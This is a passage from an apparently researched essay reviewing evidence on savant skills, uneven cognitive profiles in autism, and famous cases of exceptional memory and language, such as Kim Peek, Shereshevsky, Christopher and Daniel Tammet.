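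In 2007 Michelle Dawson, an autistic researcher in Montreal, and her colleagues published *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence*. They gave 38 autistic children both the Wechsler and Raven intelligence tests. The children's Raven scores were on average 30 percentile points higher than their Wechsler scores, and in some cases more than 70 points higher. (A percentile is the percentage of people who score lower.) Non-autistic children showed no such gap.

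Later data from the same research group show the same pattern. In Meilleur and colleagues' second study, the 43 autistic people averaged about 94 on the Wechsler and 110 on Raven's, both on the IQ scale, while the 38 non-autistic controls averaged 107 and 106. Everyone in that study had to reach the 25th percentile on Raven's, which could inflate the gap. But the larger sample had no such requirement and averaged 87 on the Wechsler and 108 on Raven's, though not everyone in it took both tests.

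Bölte, Isabel Dziobek and Poustka (2009), who were not part of Dawson's research group, compared 48 autistic people with a mixed clinical group and a typical group. Raven scores were higher than Wechsler scores only in the autistic group, and only among people whose Wechsler IQ was below 85. The gap was much smaller than Dawson had found. Some of it may be a statistical effect, because people selected for a low score on one test tend to do better on the next. The gap is probably real for many autistic people with low Wechsler scores, but its size is uncertain and it may not apply to those who score well.

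The gap matters most for children whom the Wechsler can't measure. Courchesne, Meilleur and colleagues (2015), in *Autistic children at risk of being underestimated*, tested 30 autistic children who spoke little or not at all and attended schools for the most impaired. None could complete the Wechsler, but 26 completed a version of Raven's, and 17 of those scored between the 5th and 90th percentiles. With only the Wechsler, a school would have had no evidence that these children could reason.

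A savant's low IQ may likewise understate their general ability. If someone with a Wechsler IQ of 50 has a general ability closer to 80, their chance of having a skill three standard deviations above average is about 1 in 87,000 rather than about 1 in 30 million, under the earlier assumptions of a bell curve and a correlation of 0.5. The skill would still be rare, but much less anomalous.

Laurent Mottron, a psychiatrist in the Montreal group, goes further and holds, in Marsa's account, that the peaks disappear once researchers measure intelligence with a test like Raven's. His group's results partly support him. In Meilleur and colleagues' second study, a person had a "perceptual peak" if they scored at least one standard deviation above their own Wechsler IQ on a pitch task or a block-design puzzle, in which one copies a pattern with coloured blocks. Of the autistic participants, 57.5 per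 cent had such a peak, against 13.2 per cent of controls. But the autistic group's average Wechsler IQ was 0.87 standard deviations lower, which made the threshold easier to reach. Their advantage on the pitch task was 0.73 standard deviations. So roughly half of the difference between the groups in pitch score relative to IQ came from the autistic group's lower Wechsler scores, and half from better hearing of pitch.

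Mottron's conclusion depends on Raven's matrices being a fair measure of general ability in autistic people. The test loads highly on g in the general population, but researchers can't assume it measures the same thing in a group whose scores on different tests relate to each other differently. The matrices are visual, and autistic people often do well on visual tasks, so a high Raven's score could be a peak in an uneven profile rather than a better measure of general ability. In that case, autistic profiles are as uneven as they looked. If Raven's is the better measure, they are less uneven, but a large gap between reasoning and language remains, and difficulty with language affects daily life whatever the matrices show. Either way, the Wechsler total is a poor summary of these people's abilities, which supports step 1.

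### Uneven profiles in other groups

Unevenness is evidence about autism only if it is greater in autistic people than in others. *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum* compares two broad scores from the Wechsler test for children, verbal comprehension and visual reasoning. Of 51 autistic children, 69 per cent scored at least 12 points higher on visual reasoning. Of 42 typical children, 21 per cent did, the share expected if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

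Only one of 15 children with Asperger's syndrome showed the same gap. (Asperger's was then a separate diagnosis for autistic people without an early language delay.) Even within that diagnosis there is no standard pattern. *Inter-individual cognitive variability in children with Asperger's syndrome* reports that on most tasks, some children scored below the normal range and others scored above it. A group average can hide this variation, because one child's strength cancels out another's weakness.

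Gifted children also have uneven abilities. In *The Cognitive Profile of Gifted Children Compared to Those of Their Parents*, every child had at least one high score among four broad abilities, but only 15.3 per cent scored 120 or more on all four. Few people are very good at everything, so we should expect something like this whenever researchers choose children for being very good at something.

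Studies of ADHD and dyslexia mostly find specific weaknesses, with less evidence of specific strengths. Michael Kofler and colleagues (2019) gave children with and without ADHD several tests of each of three abilities: working memory, holding back a response, and switching between tasks. Of the children with ADHD, 62 per cent had impaired working memory, 27 per cent had trouble holding back a response and 38 per cent had trouble switching. More than half had a problem with only one of the three abilities, so two children with the same diagnosis can have quite different profiles.

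Children with dyslexia and other specific learning disorders also tend to have a characteristic pattern of scores, with working memory and processing speed weaker than verbal and visual reasoning. Enrico Toffalini, David Giofrè and Cesare Cornoldi (2017) found this pattern in the Wechsler scores of 1,049 such children in Italy.

There is less evidence that dyslexia brings a compensating gift for spatial thinking, though the idea is popular. Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues (2018) combined the results of many studies and found that dyslexic people score slightly lower on visual–spatial tests on average, but that their scores vary more. Some dyslexic people could therefore have excellent spatial ability, but the results do not suggest that dyslexia usually improves it.

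### What distinguishes autistic savants from other autistic people

Most autistic people have no prodigious skill, so autism alone can't explain savant skills. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (2018), Hughes, Ward and colleagues used questionnaires to look for what distinguishes autistic savants from other autistic people. They compared 44 autistic savants, 36 autistic people without a savant skill, and 31 controls who were neither autistic nor savants. The savants were those who said they had a skill beyond the abilities of the general population. Memory was the most common skill, with 26 cases, followed by mathematics and art with 16 each. Only three people reported calendar calculation.

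On four of the 17 scales, the savants differed significantly from the other autistic group:

- They reported more sensory sensitivity, such as bright lights hurting their eyes.
- They scored higher on *systemising*, the drive to find the rules by which something works.
- They had more technical and spatial interests, including a fascination with numbers.
- They scored higher on one of four kinds of obsessional behaviour, which covers worrying and taking a long time to get things "just right".

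Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 17 comparisons, so four is more than we would expect, though none was overwhelming. The savants did not differ in social skills or communication, which counts against a theory that savants develop their skills because they pay less attention to other people and so have more time to practise. A result from Daniel and Menashe's much larger sample also counts against it, as the children with skills had slightly fewer social difficulties than the other autistic children, by a tenth of a standard deviation.

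The savants described both their skills and their traits themselves, which weakens the study. Someone who readily claims an extraordinary memory may also readily agree with strong statements about bright lights. But a general habit of agreeing should have raised the savants' scores on the other scales too, and mostly it didn't. The sample is a more serious limit, because the results may not apply to savants as severely disabled as the boys Down described. The researchers invited adults able to complete online questionnaires on their own, and 64 of the 80 autistic participants had a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome.

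Hughes and colleagues say that all four traits are features of autism in general, only stronger in savants. Their results support this for sensory sensitivity and systemising, where the autistic non-savants scored between the savants and the controls. But on the "just right" and technical scales, the autistic non-savants did not differ significantly from the controls. Savants may therefore differ from other autistic people in the kind of interests they have and not just in degree of autism, although the groups were too small to be sure.

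### The dispute over the savant label

Straus and many autistic people object that the word "savant" treats a person as a deficit plus a marvel. The definition needs both parts, since someone with the same skill and no disability is called talented. It leaves out everything between the two, such as the person's ordinary abilities, and it invites others to view the skill as a curiosity. The stereotype also affects autistic people who have no such skill. Simply Psychology notes that the belief that every autistic person has a "superpower" creates unrealistic expectations.

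The results from Raven's matrices strengthen this objection, because some of the apparent deficit may come from the test used to measure it. Reports of outstanding talents in autistic people of normal or high intelligence strengthen it too. According to *An Investigation into the Clinical and Cognitive Correlates of Savant Skills* (Bennett, 2012), these reports led researchers to reconsider definitions that had assumed intellectual impairment. If the definition doesn't require a low IQ, it is harder to say what separates a savant from an autistic person who is very good at something.

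Keeping the term "savant" has practical benefits. Straus's alternative would leave non-autistic savants without a name. A recognised term may also help schools notice skills they now miss, and Clark and colleagues recommend that teachers ask parents about exceptional skills when planning a child's education. Hughes and colleagues argue on scientific grounds that savant syndrome is a legitimate sub-group of autism, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. They chose the groups by asking about skills and then found that the groups' averages differed on some traits, which could happen with any cut-off on a continuous scale. To show a distinct type, they would need to find few people between the groups, and Mottron thinks savant ability follows a bell curve of its own. "Savant" seems defensible as a description of a striking profile, but not yet as the name of a separate condition.

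Part of this disagreement is about how to do research. Psychologists used to interpret autistic strengths mainly as side effects of a deficit. Researchers who start from neurodiversity study the autistic profile as a way of thinking in its own right and look for tests that reveal it. Meilleur and colleagues write of "strengths" and "talents" to avoid what they see as discriminatory assumptions in the older terms, and Courchesne and colleagues chose tests to suit known autistic strengths. Such tests have revealed abilities in children whom the standard test could not score. The risk is assuming that a test measures intelligence better just because a group does well on it. One safeguard is to give non-autistic people the same tests, as Dawson did. Another is to check whether the scores predict anything outside the testing room, such as how quickly a child learns something new.

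## Case reports of exceptional memory and language

Group studies seldom include anyone whose skill is as extreme as Kim Peek's, and most rely on what parents or participants say about the skill. A case report can be more thorough, because researchers may test the same person for years. One well-documented case is enough to show that a person can have a particular combination of strengths and weaknesses. But researchers need to document both the strengths and the weaknesses, and in some famous cases the evidence for the exceptional strengths is mostly anecdotal.

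### Kim Peek

Christensen scanned Peek's brain in 1988 and found a malformed cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Peek also had no corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that normally joins the two hemispheres. Christensen and Treffert suggest in Scientific American that the cerebellum may explain Peek's problems with coordination, but they have no comparable explanation for his memory. They speculate that, without the corpus callosum, his two hemispheres may have come to work in some ways as one, but they point out that some people born without it have no detectable problems. In 2008 geneticists concluded that Peek probably had FG syndrome, a rare condition linked to the X chromosome, which may account for his unusual brain but doesn't explain his memory.

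The evidence for the memory itself is less rigorous. In *Islands of Genius*, Treffert and Wallace (2003) wrote that Peek knew more than 7,600 books by heart, and Treffert and Christensen raised the figure to 9,000 a few years later. Neither article describes a test that supports its figure. Other accounts range from over 6,000, which comes from a book that Peek's father co-wrote, to at least 12,000.

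He would have had time to read that many. At his reported speed of eight to ten seconds a page, a 300-page book takes about 45 minutes, so 9,000 of them would take 22 minutes a day for 50 years. But nobody measured how much of each book he remembered. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reports that Peek read Tom Clancy's *The Hunt for Red October* in just over an hour and, when asked four months later for the name of the Russian radio operator, quoted the whole passage. This is impressive, but it is one question about one book. A better test would have been to pick titles at random from the books he was supposed to know and ask him to continue from a random sentence in each. If he had succeeded with 50 titles out of 50, we could be 95 per cent confident that he knew at least 94 per cent of the list.

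Some of Peek's other feats are easy to check. When an interviewer mentioned being born on 31 March 1956, Peek correctly replied in less than a second that it was the Saturday of an Easter weekend. He also took questions from audiences for years. His memory was therefore very likely extraordinary, even though the number of books is little more than a family estimate. The claim that one person can be very strong in some abilities and weak in others doesn't depend on that number.

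Peek's case fits Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences awkwardly, although Treffert and Christensen think it supports the theory. Most savants excel in one subject, but Peek's memory covered at least 15, from postal codes to classical music, so it doesn't belong to any one of Gardner's intelligences.

Peek was weak at abstraction. He couldn't explain many common proverbs, and when his father asked him in a restaurant to lower his voice, he slid down in his chair. (He could also pun, and he learned to repeat a literal-minded answer on purpose once he saw that it got a laugh.)

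### Shereshevsky

The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria found similar trouble with abstraction in Solomon Shereshevsky, a newspaper reporter whose memory he tested much more carefully. Shereshevsky's editor had noticed that he never took notes. Luria met him in the 1920s, tested him on and off for almost thirty years, and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky had no developmental disability, so he was not a savant.

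Luria gave Shereshevsky lists of words, numbers or meaningless syllables to repeat. He could repeat up to 70 items, forwards or backwards, if he had three or four seconds for each. He learned a table of 50 digits in about three minutes. Luria sometimes asked without warning for a list from 15 years before, and Shereshevsky would describe the room and Luria's clothes on that day before reciting the list. Luria mostly reported these tests as a story, without a full record of scores.

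Shereshevsky also explained how he remembered so much. He had *synaesthesia*, in which one sense sets off another, so sounds and numbers came to him with colours and textures. To learn a list, he turned each word into an image, placed the images along a Moscow street he knew well, and later imagined walking down the street to collect them. His mistakes fitted this account. He once left out "egg" because he had put the egg against a white wall and walked past without seeing it.

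Shereshevsky's difficulties with abstraction appeared in the same experiments. One table of digits began with the rows 1, 2, 3, 4; 2, 3, 4, 5; and 3, 4, 5, 6. He memorised it laboriously, image by image, and didn't notice the pattern. He had trouble with poetry and with words like "nothing", because every word called up a picture that got in the way of the meaning. He found faces hard to remember, since they changed with every expression.

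Luria believed that the weaknesses came from the same source as the memory. That is plausible for Shereshevsky, but plenty of people use images to memorise and have no trouble with poetry. Luria also gave the impression that Shereshevsky could hardly forget anything. The journalist Reed Johnson cast doubt on this in *The New Yorker* in 2017, reporting that a relative told him Shereshevsky had to practise for hours before his stage performances.

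### Highly superior autobiographical memory

Some people remember almost every day of their own lives without any technique. Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh (2006) described the first case, a woman they called AJ, who had written to McGaugh because she couldn't stop remembering. Given a date, she could say what weekday it was and what she had done. The researchers could check many of her answers because she had kept diaries since childhood. They once asked her, without warning, for the date of every Easter from 1980 to 2003. She wrote down all 24 in ten minutes, with one error of two days, and added what she had been doing on each. AJ is Jewish, so she had no religious reason to keep track of Easter. Yet she was poor at learning by rote and had difficulty with some tests of reasoning and mental control.

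Publicity brought other such people forward. Aurora LePort and colleagues (2012) compared 11 of them with ordinary volunteers. The 11 were far better at recalling events and their dates, as expected, because the researchers had selected them for that ability. But they scored about the same as the volunteers on most standard laboratory memory tests. Most of them cannot learn long lists of digits the way Shereshevsky could, so memory is not a single ability.

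LePort and colleagues also found differences in nine brain structures. With 11 people, it is hard to know which differences would replicate. It is also unclear whether they caused the exceptional memory or resulted from decades of remembering.

Such people can still form false memories, so they don't seem to store their days as a recording. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues (2013) tried to give false memories to 20 of them and 38 controls. In one task, the participants studied lists of related words. After words like "bed", "rest" and "tired", people often remember seeing "sleep" when it was not on the list, and both groups made this mistake. In another, the participants saw a series of photographs and then read a description with some wrong details. The group with superior memory accepted more of the false details overall than the controls did. They were also as likely as the controls to report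 having seen footage of a plane crash, though no such footage exists.

People with superior autobiographical memory therefore seem to rebuild the past from fragments, as everyone does, but they have many more of them. This is a reason not to read too much into extraordinary performance, which can come from ordinary mechanisms working unusually well.

### The twins of Oliver Sacks

In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described John and Michael, twins living in an institution who could barely do arithmetic but could name the weekday of dates thousands of years away. William Horwitz and other psychiatrists had examined their calendar skills in the 1960s, so that part of the account has independent support. But Sacks is the only source for the best-known episodes. In one, a box of matches fell to the floor, and both twins at once called out "111" and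 then murmured "37" three times, which adds up to 111. In another, they exchanged six-digit prime numbers for pleasure, and Sacks joined in using a book that listed primes of up to ten digits.

Makoto Yamaguchi questioned both episodes in 2007. People can take in only about four objects at a glance, and in a heap of 111 matches some would hide others. There are about 455 million primes of up to ten digits, so a full list would fill about 455,000 pages at 1,000 primes per page. The doubts grew in 2025, when Rachel Aviv reported in *The New Yorker* that Sacks had privately admitted to inventing details in his case histories. Neither episode should be used as evidence of what minds can do.

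### Christopher's test scores and translations

Savants seldom excel at languages. Christopher, an Englishman born in 1962, can interpret between German and Spanish, though he cannot look after himself, loses his way easily, and struggles to shave and do up buttons. He doesn't fit Treffert and Wallace's description of the rare savants with a gift for languages, as people who can memorise many languages but not understand them. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli began to study him in 1990, after the psychologists Neil O'Connor and Beate Hermelin introduced them to him.

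Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, in *The Signs of a Savant* (2011), list his scores on standard tests, all on the IQ scale:

| Test | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 14 and 32 | 75 and 76 |
| Wechsler, performance (mostly visual puzzles) | 13 and 27 | 42 and 52 |
| Wechsler, verbal | 13 and 27 | 89 and 98 |
| Columbia Greystone Mental Maturity Scale | 29 | 56 |
| Draw a Man | 14 and 32 | 40 and 63 |
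| Peabody vocabulary, English | 28 | 121 |
| Peabody vocabulary, German | 28 | 114 |
| Peabody vocabulary, French | 28 | 110 |
| Peabody vocabulary, Spanish | 28 | 89 |

Christopher's abilities look more or less uneven depending on which scores one compares. As an adult, he scored 46 points higher on the verbal half of the Wechsler than on the performance half. If the two halves correlated at 0.5, about one person in 470 would have a gap that large. At 0.75, which is closer to the actual correlation for the adult test, about one in 70,000 would. But Christopher has poor eyesight and *apraxia*, a difficulty in carrying out deliberate movements, and both make tasks like drawing a man or assembling a puzzle harder for him. His verbal score is 22 points above his score on Raven's matrices, which only require him to choose a piece. At a correlation of 0.5, about one person in seven would have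 a gap of that size.

Christopher's verbal scores are mostly average, apart from English vocabulary. If he knew only English, he would have an uneven profile but no savant skill.

His memory is uneven too. He made no errors recognising 20 spoken words and one error with 20 pictures, but he did too badly on a face recognition test to get a score. When an examiner read digits aloud at the usual rate of one a second, he could repeat between four and five. At five digits a second, he could repeat eight. Smith and colleagues suggest that the sounds fade from his short-term memory too fast for the normal pace. Sometimes he remembered the right digits but repeated them in order from lowest to highest.

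The main evidence for his knowledge of languages is a set of translations. In *Linguistic modularity?*, Smith and Tsimpli (1991) gave him passages in 16 languages, most of them from examinations for 16-year-olds. He translated aloud into English at about normal reading speed, without looking ahead. His German translation was nearly perfect. In the Italian passage, he translated a lady's open drawers as "open cassettes". The Russian passage described an unusually cold, wet October in which wooden roofs grew black, which he translated as "October was as careless cold and unhappy. The winter days were black." His Turkish and Finnish translations bore little resemblance to the originals.

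His reports of which languages he knows have also been unreliable. He claimed to know Hungarian but couldn't translate an elementary passage, and he denied knowing Russian just after partly translating some. Smith and Tsimpli judged him reasonably competent in French, German, Greek and Spanish, and fair in Norwegian, Polish and Portuguese. Beyond these, they found the number of languages more impressive than his fluency. About five years later, in a short article for *Times Higher Education*, they moved Hindi and Italian up to his better languages and Norwegian down to his weaker ones. The usual figures of 15, 20 or more than 20 languages include both those he can converse in fluently and those in which he knows only a few hundred words.

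Even so, very few professional linguists could have translated all 16 passages. Unlike the claim about Peek's 9,000 books, the claim about these translations comes with samples that anyone can compare with the originals.

### Words, word forms and syntax

Some of Christopher's mistakes show that his strength lay in knowing words and how they are built, and that he paid little attention to whether a sentence made sense. Many abstract nouns in Portuguese end in "-ção", so he made up "examinação" for "examination", where a Portuguese speaker would use "exame". The Hindi word "magar" can mean "but" or "crocodile", and he chose "but" in a story about a crocodile.

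Linguists distinguish *morphology*, how words change form (as "walk" becomes "walked"), from *syntax*, how words combine into sentences. In English, his first language, Christopher's syntax seems normal. He accepts "Which books did you throw away without looking at?" and doubts the version that ends in "looking at them". In other languages he mostly keeps to English syntax. He had no difficulty learning that subject pronouns can be left out in Spanish. But Spanish also allows the equivalent of "Who did she say that read the book?", and he consistently misjudged such sentences, presumably because the "that" is wrong in English.

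One theory held that these two features of Spanish go together, so that a child who learns the first doesn't have to learn the second separately. The idea comes from Noam Chomsky's theory of *universal grammar*, in which children are born knowing the range of possible grammars and only have to find out which settings, or *parameters*, their own language uses. Christopher learned one feature without the other. Smith and Tsimpli explain this by saying that the parameters become fixed with the first language and that he learns later languages in some other way.

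Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (*Learning the impossible*, 1993) taught Christopher two new languages, controlling what he saw and heard, so that they could watch him learn a language from the start. The first was Berber, an Afro-Asiatic language of North Africa with a rich system of word forms. Christopher began sorting the forms into tables and made very good progress.

The second language was Epun, which they invented so that parts of it would violate universal grammar. In the present and future tenses, Epun made a sentence negative by putting the verb before the subject, with no word for "not". In the past tense, the object moved to the front and the verb took a prefix. Beauman (2016) reproduces the resulting word orders on his blog:

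| | Present and future | Past |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | subject, verb, object | object, subject, verb |
| Negative | verb, subject, object | object, verb, subject |

If Epun used English words, "Sees Ann the dog" would mean "Ann does not see the dog," and "The dog saw Ann" would mean "Ann did not see the dog."

Smith and Tsimpli expected Christopher to fail at such rules, because his language faculty would reject them, and expected students to solve them as puzzles. This is roughly what happened. The psychologist Elizabeth Bates (1997) reviews the results in detail in *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind*. The four controls learned the impossible word orders, but Christopher did so only after prolonged exposure. He never mastered one oddity of the past tense that three of the four controls found easy. However, he did better than the controls on an irregular pattern of agreement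 visible in the word forms.

Nobody mastered one Epun rule, which required speakers to emphasise a sentence by adding an ending to its third word, whatever that word was. No known human language has rules that count words in this way. Grammatical rules refer to the structure of the sentence, such as its subject or its main verb. For example, to turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" because it belongs to the main clause.

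Smith and Tsimpli had expected the students to find the counting rule using general intelligence, and they take their failure as further support for universal grammar. But any student can count to three, so perhaps none of them thought of counting because they were treating Epun as a language. Bates suggests instead that any good learning system looks for whole units and their parts, in language or elsewhere, and so has difficulty learning rules that ignore them. People can still learn such rules. In a study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues (2003), German speakers learned made-up rules for Italian and Japanese, including one that put the negative after the third word.

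Christopher also failed to learn Epun's auxiliary verbs, which worked like those of English. If he carried English over into each new language, these should have been among the easiest parts to learn. Smith and Tsimpli suggest that Epun's rich word forms led him to expect a different system. Bates points out that he might have got that expectation from other languages he had studied, which the four controls had not studied.

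### British Sign Language

Smith and Tsimpli later joined the sign language specialists Gary Morgan and Bencie Woll to teach Christopher British Sign Language. This was a hard test of how far his talent extends, because signers use their hands, face and the space around them. On a test of copying meaningless arm movements, where a score below 90 per cent counts as apraxia, he had scored 29 per cent with his right hand and zero with his left.

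He had 12 hours of lessons and 12 hours of casual conversation. For comparison, the researchers taught a group of people who were themselves unusually good at languages. In her review of *The Signs of a Savant*, the linguist Diane Brentari sets out what he could and couldn't learn:

- The comparison group learned signs that resemble their meaning faster than other signs. Christopher did the reverse.
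- Signers use *classifiers*, handshapes that stand for a type of object, to show where things are and how they move. On two tests of understanding them, Christopher scored 10 and 20 per cent, and the comparison group averaged 72 and 89 per cent.
- To sign "I give you", one moves the hand away from oneself. Christopher copied the tutor's movement as he saw it, and so signed "you give me".
- Signers can make a sentence negative by shaking the head while signing the verb. By the end, he did this as well as the comparison group. He had more trouble with signs like "don't know" and "don't like", which have a special twist of the wrist.

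His success with the headshake fits his record with regular word forms in spoken languages. His failures came mostly where the grammar uses space. So how well he learns a language depends on how much else it requires of him. Brentari draws a different lesson from the fact that he was much worse at copying gestures than at signing, which is that signing is distinct from gesture. But the comparison is not quite fair to gesture, because the gestures he had to copy were meaningless, and many people find meaningful movements easier.

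Across languages, he is fairly consistently best at words, then word forms, then syntax, and worst at using context to work out what someone means. Bates thinks this order has a simple explanation. Words are frequent, and a learner can practise them one at a time by matching forms to meanings. The syntax that gave him trouble is rarer and often depends on context, where he is weak. He also spends most of his waking hours on languages. Nobody has measured how many words an ordinary adult would know after the same number of hours, so it is not certain that he learns words unusually fast.

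### Daniel Tammet

The British writer Daniel Tammet, born in 1979, both has an outstanding memory and speaks a number of languages. He has a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome, lives independently and writes books, so he can describe what he does, as Peek and Christopher could not. He says that each whole number up to 10,000 has its own shape, colour and feel, and that he experiences calculation and recall as a kind of landscape.

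In his best-known feat, Daniel Tammet publicly recited 22,514 digits of pi on 14 March 2004, setting a European record. It took him five hours and nine minutes, a rate of more than one digit a second. There is no reason to doubt the record, but it doesn't show how he learned the digits. The next year Lu Chao, a Chinese student, recited three times as many using memory techniques.

The evidence for Tammet's gift for languages is much weaker. For a television documentary in 2004, he spent a week learning Icelandic and then gave an interview in it on Icelandic television. He could clearly hold some conversation, but a friendly interview on expected topics can go well with a few hundred words and some prepared phrases, and Tammet already knew German, which is related to Icelandic. Nobody gave him a standard test of Icelandic or compared him with other experienced learners who had the same week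 and teacher. Smith and Tsimpli gave Christopher standard language tests and compared him with other learners, so his case is stronger evidence about language.

Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues at Cambridge found that Tammet could repeat 11.5 digits, where 6.5 is typical, but that his memory for faces was at the level of a six- to eight-year-old. He passed a test for synaesthesia that checks whether people give the same descriptions on different occasions. In a brain scanner, though, he did not show the activity in visual areas that the researchers expected from synaesthesia. Part of his left prefrontal cortex was unusually active instead, and they suggested that his synaesthesia is more abstract.

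It is disputed whether Tammet trained his memory with standard techniques. Before he was famous, he entered the World Memory Championships twice under his original name, Daniel Corney, and came fourth in 2000. He then took part in a study of successful competitors, which concluded that their performance came from strategies for making information memorable, not from unusual intelligence or brain structure. In *Moonwalking with Einstein* (2011), the journalist Joshua Foer, a former US memory champion, suggested that Tammet's feats might come from the same techniques. Foer asked him to describe the number 9,412 at different times and got different descriptions. He also reports that Tammet did well in a championship event that involved matching names to faces, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory result.

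Neither side can prove its case. A person may have synaesthesia and also learn memory techniques, as Shereshevsky did, and Baron-Cohen's group considered techniques as one explanation. The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz, reviewing Foer's book, asked whether it would matter if Tammet had used them. It matters a lot for the argument about kinds of minds, though hardly at all for admiring the feat. If training explains his memory, Tammet is evidence of what practice can add to a fairly typical mind. Psychologists have raised a student's digit span to almost 80 by practice alone.

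### From single cases to separate faculties

Smith and Tsimpli write in *Times Higher Education* that Christopher's case shows intelligence is "not a unitary notion", and that giving anyone a single IQ is silly. They add in their book *The Mind of a Savant* (1995) that language does not depend on general intelligence, and that the mind contains an inborn language module.

A single case can refute a claim about everybody. Christopher could translate from a dozen languages despite his difficulties in reasoning and daily life, so such difficulties don't always prevent exceptional language ability. Shereshevsky had a first-rate memory but was not good at abstraction, so the first doesn't guarantee the second. These cases are enough to establish step 1 of the argument from savants to AI, that one person can be strong in one ability and weak in another.

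But a claim about "anyone" depends on how abilities correlate across the population, and case reports are a poor guide to that. Researchers publish the cases that surprise them, so the literature is weak evidence of how often such cases occur. Even if two tests had a correlation of 0.5, the largest gap between one person's two scores in a population of a million would be about 73 IQ points.

The claim that language doesn't depend on general intelligence is based on a double dissociation: Christopher has good language and poor general ability, while some children have poor language and normal general ability. Bates has a strong reply. Normal children learn most of their grammar between the ages of about one and a half and three, so grammar cannot require more general intelligence than a three-year-old has. Even on his worst tests, Christopher performs like a five-year-old, and he has had decades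 to learn. Showing that grammar needs no general intelligence would require finding someone who learned it without even a two-year-old's abilities. Bates compares Christopher to a carpenter who builds a house with a hammer and a handsaw because he has plenty of time and does nothing else.

The other half of the double dissociation also has problems. In the early 1990s, the linguist Myrna Gopnik described a British family in which many members seemed unable to learn regular grammatical endings but could cope with irregular forms. This looked like a fault in grammar alone. When Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1995) tested the family at length, however, the affected members were equally bad at regular and irregular forms, and did worse than their unaffected relatives on many tasks that did not involve grammar, or even language.

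Even if language is a separate system in Christopher's adult brain, it doesn't follow that he was born with it. Bates observes that some people with intellectual disability can identify every American car made since the Second World War, yet nobody concludes that humans have an inborn module for cars. A specialised system can result from learning. Small early differences, such as a slight left-hemisphere advantage with sequences, could grow over years of practice into a sharp division of labour. A double dissociation doesn't even prove that there are separate modules, as David Plaut (1995) showed with a computer model he trained to link written words to their meanings. The model had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, but damage in one place mainly impaired abstract words, and damage in another mainly impaired concrete ones.

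Bates also questions how to describe the case. Christopher's test scores fit a man with generally low abilities and a special talent for language, but they also fit a man with normal language, a severe visual and spatial impairment and an all-consuming hobby.

### Williams syndrome

The medical cause of Christopher's condition is uncertain, and there is nobody else like him to study. Williams syndrome is more informative because it is known to result from the loss of a small stretch of chromosome 7, and it affects enough people for researchers to check whether the first striking cases were typical.

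Early reports, many of them from Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues in California, described adolescents with Williams syndrome who had IQs of around 50 and could barely draw, but who spoke fluently and used surprising words. Other writers took this as proof that language can develop intact without general intelligence. Smith and Tsimpli cited Williams syndrome as the main evidence for that view and argued that Christopher's case confirmed it.

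Later studies, reviewed by Bates, found much less separation. On most language tests, older children and adolescents with the syndrome performed close to their mental age, well below others their age. They still made many grammatical errors as adults. Young children with the syndrome were severely delayed in every aspect of language. They did not begin to use grammar until their vocabulary and general ability had reached about the level of a typical two-year-old, as one would expect if grammar requires some general ability.

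The early impression that people with Williams syndrome have exceptional language had some basis. They have a good short-term memory for sounds, are unusually good at repeating new words, and tend to speak more colourfully than others of the same mental age. Observers who hear such speech easily assume that the grammar is equally good. Researchers also often compared them with people with Down syndrome of similar IQ, whose language is usually at or below their mental age. This comparison made language that was ordinary for their mental age look like a special strength.

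The adult profile is also a poor guide to how the condition begins. Adults with Williams syndrome are better at vocabulary and worse with numbers than adults with Down syndrome. Sarah Paterson and colleagues (1999) compared toddlers with the two conditions and found that both groups were equally delayed in vocabulary, while those with Williams syndrome were better at telling small numbers of objects apart. The adult pattern therefore develops over the years, though a researcher who had seen only the adults might have concluded that the missing genes spare a language module and damage a number module. To find out how an exceptional ability like Christopher's or Tammet's arises, researchers would need to follow children while the skill is growing, or try to produce it in people who don't have it.

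## Experiments on how savant skills arise

There are two main explanations of savant skills. One is that savants learn in the same way as other people but practice one subject for far more hours, because it interests them far more. The other is that a savant's brain perceives or learns differently, so they pick up things other people would miss after the same experience. Both could be true of one person. For example, a child who hears pitch unusually precisely has an extra reason to practice the piano.

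If practice is enough to explain savant skills, ordinary people should get close to savant levels with training, and savants should be no better than anyone else when they start a new skill. If the skills depend on a difference in the brain, savants should have an advantage before they practise, and brain damage might release a skill without any training. As with Tammet, the answer matters because a different way of perceiving is better evidence than practice that minds can differ in kind.

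### Working out a weekday

Calendar calculation needs only small sums, though it seems like good evidence that savants have different brains because hardly anyone can do it. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date falls one weekday later each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. To find the weekday of 4 July 1976, we can count from 1 January 1900, a Monday, and ignore whole weeks.

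1. From then to 1 January 1976 is 76 years, with 18 leap days (1904 to 1972, as 1900 was not a leap year). 76 + 18 = 94, which is 13 weeks and 3 days, so 1 January 1976 was a Thursday.
2. The months from January to June 1976 exceed four weeks by 3, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 2 days. These add up to 14, or exactly two weeks, so 1 July was also a Thursday.
3. 4 July was three days later, so it was a Sunday.

Someone who has memorised a number for each month can work out the weekday of a date in a few seconds. The calendar repeats every 28 years (unless a skipped leap year like 1900 falls in between) and every 400 years without exception, so a date thousands of years away is hardly more difficult than a recent one. The mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway could do this calculation. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* suggests that few other people without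 a disability can do it because few are interested enough to learn.

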